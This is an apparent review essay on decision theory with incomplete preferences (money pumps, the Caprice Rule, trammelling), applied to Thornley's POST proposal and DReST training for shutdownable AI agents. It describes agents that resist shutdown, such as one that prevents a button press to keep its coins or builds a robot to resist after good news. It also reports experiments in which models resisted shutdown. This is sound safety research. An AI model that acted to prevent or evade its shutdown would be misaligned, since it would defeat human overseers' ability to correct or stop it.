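1. If they would then have anchovy less often than before, Wentworth gives up his veto for certain. If Lorell never did the same, they would have anchovy at least as often as before, and if Lorell always did, they would have it less often. The frequency changes continuously with Lorell's probability, so by the intermediate value theorem some probability leaves it unchanged.
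2. If they would have anchovy more often than before, Lorell gives up the veto for certain and they adjust Wentworth's probability in the same way.

In the example, if Lorell gives up the veto with probability *q*, they have anchovy on 20 + 50(1 − *q*) evenings on average. This equals the original 50 when *q* is 0.4.

They draw the random numbers once, when they sign, so the contract is a gamble. There is a 40% chance that Lorell gives up the veto and gets 160 instead of 170. Otherwise they eat anchovy every evening, and Wentworth gets 70 instead of 90. An agent with both sets of utilities would prefer the contract to keeping the vetoes, although it wouldn't prefer either of the contract's possible results to keeping them. That violates Negative Dominance, so someone who accepts that principle won't consider the contract an improvement. Here the pair could avoid the problem by agreeing that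 Lorell will give way on exactly 20 of the 50 evenings.

Lorell and Wentworth can also bargain over the value of *q* in the contract. Lorell gains 40 − 50*q* on average and Wentworth gains 100*q* − 20, so both benefit from any *q* between 0.2 and 0.8. Soares says that how capable agents would divide such gains depends on what each considers fair, as well as on their utilities.

### The general claim and its limits

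Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if, for some three options, the agent prefers one to another but has no preference between either of them and the third, as with mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. The sweetening test detects this pattern. They claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences over a finite number of options can always complete them, perhaps at random, in a way that only shifts probability from less preferred options to more preferred ones.

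If an agent's preferences contain no such trio, we can sort its options into groups, with no preference inside a group and a strict ranking between groups. Numbering the groups gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell therefore think that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, and that an agent able to change its preferences will end up maximising utility. They also apply the argument to markets, concluding that either a market already acts like a single utility maximiser, or someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

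They present this as a sketch and admit several gaps in it:

- Both parties look only at the next swap when they trade, yet they sign the contract because of what will happen later.
- If they did look ahead when trading, they would value a pizza partly for what they could get for it. Mushroom would be valuable if vegetarians kept offering sausage in exchange, and would lose that value as time ran out. The contract would have to be a policy for changing circumstances, not a fixed ranking.
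- The parties might disagree about which offers to expect. If Wentworth expected 20 evenings with mushroom but Lorell expected only 4, no pair of probabilities would suit both.
- If one of the swaps never comes up, filling the gaps may gain them nothing.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* added that the argument works only if trades are reversible and come up repeatedly. If neither of two people would give up their own life to save the other's, the pair's joint preferences have a gap, but no later trade can compensate the one who dies.

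### Does the gain survive a better rule?

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which is to veto any trade that isn't a strict improvement. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni won't stay with mushroom, so it already gets what the contract was supposed to provide. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen also denies that agents with gaps in their preferences play strictly dominated strategies.

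Another commenter tried to restore the argument by adding an earlier choice in which the agent can pay to complete its preferences. In the single-sweetening case, a student who tosses a coin at each choice ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A+ a quarter of the time. If they instead committed to declining in spring and taking A+ in autumn with probability 3/4, they would still have a 1/4 chance of B, but their 1/2 chance of A would become a chance of A+. This is worth half a point of money on average, so the student should be willing to pay for it. The commenter dropped the objection on realising that a student who follows the Caprice Rule never signs for A, so there is nothing to pay for.

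In the pizza example with 70 evenings, what the Caprice Rule permits depends on when the pair start planning. If they plan all the evenings together, the rule forbids them to keep both vetoes, because accepting each swap once would make both of them better off. But if they start planning only when they have mushroom and anchovy is the only alternative, keeping mushroom isn't dominated. The contract works because they sign it before they know which pizza they will start with. To match it, an agent following the Caprice Rule must also choose its plan before it knows this, and then stick to the plan.

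### Agents that don't look ahead

One could object that real agents are often too short-sighted to use the Caprice Rule, and so would do better to fill the gaps in their preferences. Thornley replies that if an agent can see that A+ will be available later, it can follow the rule and keep its gaps. If it can't, it won't know that it has missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won.

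As a commenter pointed out, a short-sighted agent with cyclic preferences has no reason to change either. Gustafsson's academic could pay $20 for each swap forever and be satisfied every time. Agents with incomplete preferences differ from agents with cyclic preferences in this respect only when they look ahead and can follow a plan.

Wentworth had objected that real agents seldom know their future trades. By the later discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, he had become "reasonably optimistic" that incomplete preferences could work, though he still thought it an open question whether a rule like Caprice would make the gaps in an agent's preferences show up reliably in its behavior.

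Thornley's dilemma leaves open the possibility that a designer who looks ahead could complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility and add that evolution or the training of an AI system could serve as the designer. Thornley accepts that a designer can sometimes improve a short-sighted agent's results this way. But this doesn't support the traditional claim that advanced agents will complete their own preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

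### When committing in advance doesn't help

Thornley also argues that whether the designer can reduce the chance of a dominated outcome depends on which offers are likely. Suppose the agent will face one of two cases:

| Case | If it chooses A | If it chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ends up with A | It can then choose between B and A+ |
| 2 | It can then choose between A and B+ | It ends up with B |

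The agent doesn't look ahead, so it sees the same choice between A and B in both cases. It ends up with a dominated option if it chooses A in case 1 or B in case 2. Let *p* be the probability that it chooses A. If the cases are equally likely, the chance of a dominated outcome is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

If the two cases are equally likely, the agent has a one-half chance of ending up with a dominated option whether the designer commits it to A, commits it to B or leaves it to toss a coin. If case 1 has a probability of 0.6 and case 2 a probability of 0.4, the chance is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses A. Committing the agent to B minimizes this chance, but only reduces it to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and the agent could then use the Caprice Rule to avoid dominated outcomes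 altogether.

But a designer may care about more than the chance of a dominated outcome. Suppose the cases are equally likely and the designer makes the agent indifferent between A and B. The agent still tosses a coin at the first choice, so it still ends up with a dominated option half the time. At the second choice, it always takes A+ over B and B+ over A, whereas an agent with a gap would take them only half the time if it chose by tossing a coin. The chance of getting A+ or B+ therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while accountancy and music remain equally likely. Completing the agent's preferences moves probability from A to A+ and from B to B+, as Wentworth and Lorell claimed it could.

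Short-sighted agents with complete preferences can benefit from commitments too, so Thornley suspects that the argument is more about the value of commitments than about gaps in preferences. Suppose an agent cares only about money and can take either a job that pays 10 or one that pays 9 with a 60% chance of promotion to a job that pays 11. If it doesn't look ahead, it takes the first job. A designer could commit it to the second, which pays 10.2 on average. This would also reduce the chance of missing something better from 0.6 to 0.4. If the second job paid 5 before promotion, the same commitment would reduce that chance by as much, but the average pay would be 8.6, which is less than the first job pays. Minimising the chance of a dominated outcome is therefore not always a good aim for a designer.

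### What training might do

If the designer is a training process, its effect on gaps depends on what it rewards. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. In a common training set-up, where the agent gets a numerical reward for each action and can always tell what situation it is in, there is always an optimal policy that never chooses at random. Training may therefore leave the agent with complete preferences even if nobody intended this.

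A different reward can have the opposite effect. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. The agents could press a button to make the game last longer. The reward was designed to keep them from favouring any particular length. They learned to choose each available length with nearly equal probability, and still collected almost as many coins as possible in the time available.

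These experiments show that training can produce the random choices Thornley wants, at least in simple environments, but they don't test whether a more capable agent that can change its own preferences would keep them incomplete. Thornley argues that money pumps would give such an agent no reason to complete its preferences if it can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson might call this agent irrational, but a designer cares only whether it can be built.

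### Would the agent protect its gaps?

An agent usually has a reason to protect its strict preferences. If the student prefers A to A-, they won't want a pill that reverses this preference, because they would then choose A- when they could have A. But if they have a preferential gap between A and B, a pill that makes them prefer A would only lead them to choose A over B, which they don't currently object to.

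An agent may fill the gaps in its preferences even if it doesn't need to do so to avoid dominated options. *The Shutdown Problem* acknowledges this as an unsolved difficulty for proposals that rely on gaps. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that agents will often prefer to keep their gaps, because filling them would lead to other choices that look bad by their current preferences. Thornley wasn't convinced by a short version of the argument.

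The student has a reason to reject some ways of filling the gaps in their preferences. If a pill made them prefer any accountancy job to any job in music, they would take accountancy at (0, 1) over the orchestra at (10, 0), even though they now strictly prefer the orchestra. But this objection doesn't apply to a fixed weight of 0.45 on love, since it preserves all their strict preferences.

Even a small cost could rule out filling the gap. Suppose the student has to choose between A and B, and adopting the fixed weight would cost 0.1 points of money. With that weight, they would choose accountancy and end up with (0, 9.9). They could have had (0, 10) by keeping the gap and choosing accountancy anyway, so the Caprice Rule forbids them to pay. Thornley suggests a similar defence for the AI agents he proposes, whose preferences have gaps only between courses of events that last different lengths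 of time. Filling those gaps would use up resources and wouldn't help the agent achieve more in any given length of time.

This defence assumes that the agent would lose more than it gained by filling the gaps in its preferences. But a fixed weight also makes planning easier. If planning takes time or computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals, the benefit of easier planning might outweigh the loss, and the agent would then have a reason to adopt a fixed weight.

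## Whether the rules leave the preferences incomplete

Even an agent that never decides to fill the gaps in its preferences may end up acting as if it had. In the single-souring case, a student turns down the accountancy job, A, in spring and chooses in autumn between the orchestra, B, and accountancy at a lower salary, A-. The Caprice Rule and DSM both then require the student to choose B. Someone who saw only the autumn choice would see the student take the orchestra every time, as a student who preferred it to A- would.

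*Trammelling* is the process by which a rule against dominated outcomes makes an agent with gaps in its preferences behave as if those preferences were complete. In the love-and-money model, the student starts with no preference between the orchestra at (10, 0) and any accountancy job with a money score between 6⅔ and 15. Once they have turned down the accountancy job at (0, 10), the rule requires them to refuse any with a money score below 10, which settles 40% of that range. They can still go either way between 10 and 15. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen considers the worry that enough choices like this would make the agent act just like one with complete preferences.

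### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows its decision tree. They start from a distinction Bradley makes. An option is *permissible* if the rule allows the agent to choose it, *mandatory* if the rule allows nothing else, and *chosen* if the agent takes it. In spring, A and B are both permissible, so neither is mandatory. The student has to choose one of them, but choosing B doesn't make it mandatory.

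On this view, A- was already impermissible in spring, when the student could compare it with A, so nothing changes in autumn. A student who refuses A- later is only carrying out one of the plans that the rule allowed at the start. Petersen and Chen give the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can tell which one it will reach, but only because it has already picked one arbitrarily.

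Petersen and Chen concede that at this stage a complete ranking may predict what the agent does. There are five completions for A, A- and B, since B can rank above A, level with A, between A and A-, level with A-, or below A-. If the student declines A to join the orchestra, only the first two fit, and both put B above A-. They consider this harmless because the student is on the way to a freely chosen outcome.

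The student may face more choices after joining the orchestra. If they expected these choices or gave them some probability, the original tree already included them, with the uncertain ones as possible results of chance events, and the student's plan covered them. So on this argument, only choices the student had never thought of can cause trammelling. Petersen describes the argument as conceptual, not as a theorem.

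### Does the completion happen at the start?

Wentworth objected that Petersen and Chen had defined the problem away. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the rule "frontloads all the trammelling". He thinks the objection holds even though nobody can predict which complete ranking the agent will act on. If an agent's preferences gradually and unpredictably became complete, we would still say that they had become complete.

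Petersen replied that trammelling means the set of permissible options shrinks as the agent makes repeated choices, and that picking a plan at the start doesn't shrink that set. Picking an option also doesn't reveal a preference for it. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ if it faced the same menu again. If it did, anyone who had inferred a preference for B from the first choice would have predicted the second one wrongly.

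Wentworth's description fits some decision trees better than others. Without chance events, an agent using DSM can keep switching between A and B while both remain available, so it has settled on neither. Its behaviour starts to look complete only when it gives one of them up. With chance events, it may have to commit much earlier. Wentworth is right about the student, for example, when a coin toss decides which summer programme they attend, because they can then avoid an expected loss only by choosing a whole plan in spring and sticking to it.

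Another critic raised the single-sweetening case, in which the student can sign for A or move on to a choice between B and A+. A student who foresees A+ must decline A in spring, so the critic complained that the rule makes the agent reliably choose one incomparable option over another. Petersen answered that A+ and B both remain permissible outcomes, so neither is mandatory. Both descriptions are accurate, since the student always turns the firm down in spring but may still end up as an accountant. Which description matters more depends on whether we care only about the agent's final outcome or also about the choices that lead to it.

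Wentworth eventually restated his question in terms of *revealed preferences*, the preferences we would infer from an agent's behavior. He asked whether a capable agent that follows DSM in a rich environment would still reveal any gaps.

### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

Some commenters suspected that the rules would not leave the preferences incomplete. One asked Thornley whether an agent that refuses anything worse than an option it has turned down could ever appear to violate completeness to an observer who saw only its decisions.

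In a single tree without chance events, the suspicion is correct if the agent's preferences are transitive. For any undominated outcome the agent reaches, some completion of its preferences ranks that outcome first among those available. The completion doesn't reverse any strict preference, because the agent didn't prefer any other available outcome to the one it reached.

Across several trees, a single complete ranking may no longer fit the student's choices. Suppose the student sometimes takes A+ and sometimes takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B. A complete ranking allows this only if A+ and B rank equally. But then B+, a slightly better orchestra than B, must rank above A+, so the student should never take A+ from a menu of A+, B and B+. Petersen points out that if they sometimes do, their choices are consistent with incomplete preferences but not with a complete ranking.

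Petersen also gives a version with two choices in a row. Suppose the student first picks a placement from A and B+, then a second from A+ and B, and cares about the combined scores:

| First placement | Second placement | Combined (love, money) | Does DSM permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (0, 21) | Yes |
| B+ | A+ | (11, 11) | Yes |
| B+ | B | (21, 0) | Yes |
| A | B | (10, 10) | No, because (11, 11) is better |

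A student who starts with A must take A+ next, while one who starts with B+ can take either A+ or B. Someone with a complete ranking of the four placements could produce any one of the three permitted results, but no single ranking allows all three. A student with a complete ranking who chooses two accountancy placements must rank A at least as high as B+, which puts A+ above B. One who chooses two music placements must rank B at least as high as A+. A single run therefore wouldn't reveal that the student's preferences are incomplete, though we might discover it if we could repeat the same pair of choices many times.

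Thornley described a test that needs only one run. We must already know that the student prefers A+ to A. The student first chooses A over B, then swaps A for B, and finally keeps B when they could swap it for A+. The first two choices show that they have no strict preference between A and B, and the third shows that they aren't indifferent. None of these choices leaves them with anything worse than what they have turned down.

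The test works only if each offer comes as a surprise. A student who knew about all three offers might have preferred B all along and taken A first, knowing they could swap it later. Thornley also accepts that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences can explain any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

Gaps would be easier to find if the agent told us every option it considered acceptable. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment that let people select several alternatives from each menu. In such an experiment, the student would select both A+ and B+ from a menu of A+, B and B+, whereas someone indifferent between A+ and B would select only B+.

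Since a complete ranking can always explain an agent's behaviour afterwards, one commenter asked why we shouldn't just build an agent with complete preferences. But an agent with one fixed ranking would reproduce only some of the results that DSM permits. To reproduce them all, a designer would need something like an agent that picks a ranking at random before it starts. Another commenter proposed this as a general description of agents with incomplete preferences, with a die roll selecting a utility function, and Thornley thought it sounded roughly right.

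In the love-and-money model, however, the die would have to determine more than the weight on love, because DSM permits the job managing the orchestra's finances, which the student would not choose under any single weight.

### Options the agent had not thought of

An agent can also face choices to which it had given no probability at all. Suppose the student chooses between A and B in spring, believes that the choice is final, and joins the orchestra. In autumn an accountancy firm or another orchestra makes an unexpected offer:

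| Unexpected offer | What the student may do |
|---|---|
| A, the job they turned down | Take A or keep B |
| A+, at a higher salary | Take A+ or keep B |
| A-, at a lower salary | Keep B |
| B+, a better orchestra | Take B+ |

The offer of A surprises the student but doesn't add a new outcome. Petersen proves that in such cases, without chance events, the choice remains arbitrary among all the initially acceptable outcomes that are still available. This holds because removing some outcomes can't make another unacceptable.

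The offer of A- does add a new outcome, and Petersen accepts that trammelling occurs in this case. The student compared A with B in spring and B with A- in autumn, but never faced a choice among all three. They have a preferential gap between B and A-, yet must keep B.

A student who had known about A- in advance would do the same thing, but Petersen wouldn't call that trammelling, because the informed student faced one decision among three outcomes while the surprised student faced two separate decisions. This distinction makes sense if we want to know whether the set of permissible options has shrunk, but it is less helpful if, like Wentworth, we want to know how the agent will behave.

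The rule behind the table is *Global-DSM*, Petersen's extension of DSM to unforeseen choices. The agent attaches the newly discovered choices to its original tree, at the point it has reached, and applies DSM to the combined tree. In effect, it never picks an option worse than one it knew it could have had earlier. It ignores anything it has since learned about the branches it left behind. If the student signs for A and then hears that the orchestra would have led to an offer of A+, they have been unlucky, but someone indifferent between A and B could have made the same mistake.

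Unforeseen choices also give Petersen a reason to require transitivity, which most of the earlier theorems didn't need. Suppose a student prefers accountancy to teaching and teaching to research, but has a gap between accountancy and research. They choose research over accountancy, and then a teaching post comes up. Research is worse than teaching, and teaching is worse than the accountancy job they gave up, so the combined tree rules out both jobs still available. With transitive preferences, the student would have preferred accountancy to research and wouldn't have chosen research.

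### How many gaps stay open

Suppose the only jobs the student could ever have are A, A-, B and B-. They can rank the two accountancy jobs against each other, and likewise the two music jobs, but have a gap between any job in one profession and any job in the other. Petersen calls groups like these *comparability classes*, meaning that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes.

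The main result says that an agent following Global-DSM will always have at least as many options left open as there are classes. It rests on three assumptions:

- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Comparability is transitive too, so if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z.
- There are no chance events.

The options that stay open are the best ones in each class. In the example these are A and B, whatever the student has done before. We can check this against the four gaps they start with:

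| Gap | Earlier choice that could settle it | What the student must then take |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | Either |
| A- and B | B over A | B |
| A and B- | A over B | A |
| A- and B- | B- over A | B- |
| A- and B- | A- over B | A- |

Global-DSM rules out an option only because of a better one, and nothing is better than A or B. The same reasoning applies to Thornley's policy of refusing anything worse than what one has turned down. He says an agent following this policy will act as if its preferences were complete only once it has turned down something better than one of the two options in every pair between which it lacks a preference. He adds that, depending on the details, this might take a very long time or never happen. If each class has a best option, it can't happen, because the agent will never have turned down anything better than those best options.

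Petersen and Chen's conceptual argument may not convince everyone, but Petersen notes that a sceptic can apply results like this one to trees the agent knows in advance. The best options in each class stay open in those trees too.

Petersen describes the result as an upper limit on trammelling. More precisely, it gives a minimum number of gaps that stay open, which can be small compared with the total. If each profession had a hundred jobs that the student could rank strictly, there would be 10,000 gaps between them. The result guarantees that one stays open. It doesn't imply that the other 9,999 will close, which would depend on what the student turned down.

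The guarantee also applies only when the best options are available. It doesn't cover a student choosing between the fortieth-best accountancy job and the sixtieth-best music job. If salaries could always be higher, the accountancy class would have no best job, and the result wouldn't guarantee that any accountancy job stayed open.

### Gaps that a large improvement would close

The assumption that comparability is transitive excludes many ordinary gaps. The student can't compare accountancy at (0, 10) with music at (10, 0), but they prefer accountancy at (0, 16) to both. They can therefore compare the improved accountancy job with each of the other two jobs, which they can't compare with each other. Any gap that a large enough improvement to one option would close violates the assumption, and the gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is probably of this kind.

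Another of Petersen's results doesn't need classes. If the agent can't compare certain options with each other, and no option at all is better than any of them, the choice among them stays arbitrary. This helps little in the love-and-money model, because (0, 16) is better than both of the student's jobs.

Without these guarantees, a gap can become very narrow. Suppose the student is in the orchestra at (10, 0) and receives a series of unexpected offers from accountancy firms at (0, 11), (0, 12), (0, 13) and (0, 14). They may refuse them all, but if they do, they must then refuse any accountancy job that pays less than 14 and accept any that pays 15 or more. Only weights on love from about 0.583 to 0.6 fit this behaviour, although the student's preferences still allow any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. They now choose between this orchestra and accountancy jobs almost as someone with complete preferences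 would.

The narrowing doesn't extend to better jobs. If the student later has to choose between music at (20, 0) and accountancy at (0, 20), they may take either, since neither is worse than anything they have turned down. Williams's step-by-step method is stricter. It would have ruled out every weight below 0.583 when the student refused (0, 14), and music scores higher under every remaining weight. Global-DSM therefore preserves more of the original gaps, and an agent whose opportunities keep improving might never lose them all.

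Petersen leaves open what happens when unforeseen options and chance events occur together, though Petersen and Chen suspect that the main conclusions would still hold. In a later paper listed on PhilPeople, Petersen looks for the most permissive rule. That rule would exclude only the options it had to, so an agent that met the paper's requirements could not avoid any trammelling that remained.

The bound works best for preferential gaps that remain however much either option is improved. Petersen illustrates it with options that have two features. The agent can compare two options only if they share the first feature, and then it prefers the one with more of the second. However many choices the agent faces, the best option for each value of the first feature remains permissible. The AI agents that Thornley proposes are meant to have gaps like this, with the time before shutdown as the first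 feature.

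## AI agents designed to have no preference about when they are shut down

Thornley wants AI agents to have gaps of this kind because an agent that cares how long it keeps running has a reason to interfere with its shutdown. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley argues that ensuring agents never have the means to resist would be difficult and would mean giving up much of the benefit of equipping them with web browsers, text channels and robot limbs. He therefore looks for preferences that would give an agent no motive to resist.

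### Why a preference either way causes trouble

Suppose an agent collects coins. It will end up with three if someone presses the button and five if nobody does. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, but the agent can change it:

| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to prevent the pressing | 10% | 4.8 |
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 4 |
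| Tries to press the button | 90% | 3.2 |

An agent that wants as many coins as possible will try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it expected more coins with the button pressed, it would try to press the button itself. Thornley proved a general version of this result, which David Thorstad sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The result applies to agents that have transitive preferences that don't depend on what other options are available, prefer higher chances of better results, treat equally good lotteries as interchangeable, use backward induction, and don't care in itself whether they have interfered with the button.

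An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two options only if it is indifferent between them. If it expected exactly five coins whether it was shut down early or late, it would have no motive to interfere with the shutdown button, but one more coin for either outcome would give it a motive. Designers would have to keep the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent in every situation. An agent with a preferential gap between the outcomes would still lack a preference if one improved slightly, so its designers would not need to balance them exactly.

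Stuart Armstrong proposed doing the balancing automatically by adding a correction to the agent's utility function. Thornley objects that Armstrong's agents behave as if certain that nobody will shut them down. They would make long-term investments even when they were almost sure to be shut down before the investments paid off, and would have no reason to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command.

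Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows much about dangerous situations. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what he finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI agent might likewise prefer in general to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, because it cares what people want or takes the request as evidence that continuing would end badly. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers from the theorem alone that agents will resist shutdown when it matters. But the objection relies on the agent caring about people's wishes or the harm they fear, and Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to give the agent the right goals.

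Experiments on current systems are inconclusive. Thorstad describes one in which Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

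### Preferences only between runs of the same length

POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a whole course of events, and its length is the time before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The coin collector would prefer a short run with three coins to a short run with two. It would have no preference between either of these and a long run with five coins, or five hundred. The agent reliably takes the better of two runs of the same length and chooses at random between runs of different lengths.

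An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would sometimes resist, which sounds dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, because people may shut it down early even if it resists, or leave it running even if it complies. An agent that gave some running time a probability of exactly zero could never change its mind, whatever it learned, and might accept any bet against that running time. So outside simple test environments, the agent always chooses between lotteries that give some probability to all the same running times.

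The July 2026 version of Thornley's paper states the main result as follows: together with other conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. Thornley calls this *Neutrality+*. The January 2026 version derives it in stages:

1. POST and three further conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths. One of the three is Negative Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson reject. Thornley adds that designers could also train this pattern of preferences directly.
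2. If an agent has no preference among several lotteries, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which free flavour you get. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't give the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.
3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability from one length to another. More exactly, if X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses X. This is *Neutrality*.
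4. For runs of any one length, the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms, so a utility function represents them. Designers fix how the functions for different lengths compare by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. Neutrality+ then follows from Neutrality, transitivity and a weak form of independence.

In symbols, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | *l*) > Σ u(Y | *l*),

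where the sums cover every possible length *l*, and u(X | *l*) is the expected utility of X if the run has that length. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given its choice.

A person who was certain that nothing they did could affect their chance of dying at any moment would behave in roughly this way, and could still plan ahead. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is worth $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of $2 across the two cases. The second is worth nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a total of $3, so the agent chooses the second option.

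### Passing up three coins

Suppose the coin collector knows exactly how long each run will last. It can take a short run with three coins, or move on to a choice between a long run with five coins and a short run with two. This is the single-souring case again, with three coins as A, two coins as A- and the long run as B. An agent that makes each choice separately can turn down the three coins to pursue the long run, then choose the short run with two coins.

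Under both the Caprice Rule and DSM, an agent that has passed up three coins must take the long run. Someone who watched only this later choice would see it reliably delay shutdown, and on Thornley's behavioural definition the agent would count as preferring the long run in that situation.

The agent would have to choose the long run over two coins in a short run even if the long run had no coins, because the two coins are worse than an option it turned down and the long run is not. So this instance of trammelling can look like a very strong preference against shutdown.

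The same rules can also favour shutdown, so they don't favour long runs in general. If the agent passes up a long run with five coins and then chooses between a long run with four and a short run with three, it must take the short run. But this doesn't help someone who wants the agent to stop after it has passed up the three coins.

### Would the agent pay to keep running?

Thornley's account implies that this behaviour wouldn't carry over to a real shutdown. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over lotteries with the same possible lengths, and Thornley argues that it will face only such lotteries once it is in use. The Caprice Rule would then have no gaps to apply to. The gaps would still matter indirectly, because designers instil them during training so that the agent later ignores the probability of each length.

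The practical test is whether the agent would spend resources to make a longer run more likely. To apply it to the coin example, suppose that no plan makes either length certain, and that delaying shutdown costs one coin:

| Plan | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Sum | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the three coins | 3 coins (99% likely) | 3 coins (1% likely) | 6 | 3 |
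| Move on and allow shutdown | 2 coins (99% likely) | 5 coins (1% likely) | 7 | 2.03 |
| Move on and pay to delay shutdown | 1 coin (1% likely) | 4 coins (99% likely) | 5 | 3.97 |

If the designers have trained the agent to give coins equal weight in short and long runs, it will move on and allow shutdown, since that plan has the highest sum. It won't pay the coin to make a long run almost certain, so it passes the test.

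But 99 times out of 100 it will end up with two coins when it could have taken three. Its own preferences allow this, because it doesn't care how unlikely the five coins are. In effect, it now takes a loss deliberately instead of by accident. Designers could avoid this particular loss by giving more weight to coins in short runs. If the weights matched the original odds of 99 to 1, the agent would take the three coins and still refuse to pay for a delay.

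The argument that the agent won't resist shutdown also assumes that resisting would leave it less able to achieve its goals. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for those goals. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because it happens to be the best site. Thornley would guard against such accidents by providing several ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also create other agents that resist. Thornley replies that the easiest agents for it to create are copies of itself, which would be neutral too.

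### Planning to resist if the news is good

Neutrality+ violates independence, which creates a different problem for choices over time. Thornley gives the example of an agent that earns money and is about to learn the result of a coin toss. Before learning the result, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the result is favourable.

| Outcome | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
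|---|---|---|
| Late shutdown with $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Early shutdown with $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Late shutdown with $5 | 10% | 40% |

The robot raises average earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves average earnings given early shutdown at $2. The agent therefore builds the robot if it costs nothing. If the agent weights the two lengths equally, it would pay up to about 42 cents, but not the $1 that the robot costs in Thornley's more realistic version.

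If the agent hasn't built the robot, it won't resist after good news, because resistance would then only reduce its earnings at each length. So it can favour a plan that it will later prefer to abandon. This complicates the earlier defence of preferential gaps, in which plans only settle choices between options the agent doesn't rank. An agent that kept to plans even against its later preferences could plan to resist after good news, and then do so even without a robot. Designers would need the agent to keep to its plan unless it comes to prefer another option.

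Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because an agent usually has to give something up to make one. If an agent does make one, it will choose the method that requires the least sacrifice and won't give up anything more to hide it, so people will probably notice in time to shut it down.

### Training with DReST

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same environment many times and can't remember earlier rounds. In round *i*, its reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

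λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the highest total value it could collect at that length. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run.

The other factor rewards varying the length. With two lengths and λ at 0.9, repeating the first round's length in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that, for an agent without memory, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length half the time and collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

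Their first experiments used simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new environments. They trained agents in 976 coin-collecting gridworlds and tested them in 200 others. Each gridworld had a delay button and was at most five squares by five. The agents were neural networks, which they trained for 100 million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. Comparison agents received an ordinary reward for every coin.

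The *usefulness* score is the average share the agent collects of the coin value available at the length it chose. The *neutrality* score measures how random the choice of length is. It is calculated as −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), and with two lengths it runs from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split.

| Training | Usefulness on new gridworlds | Neutrality on new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
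| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

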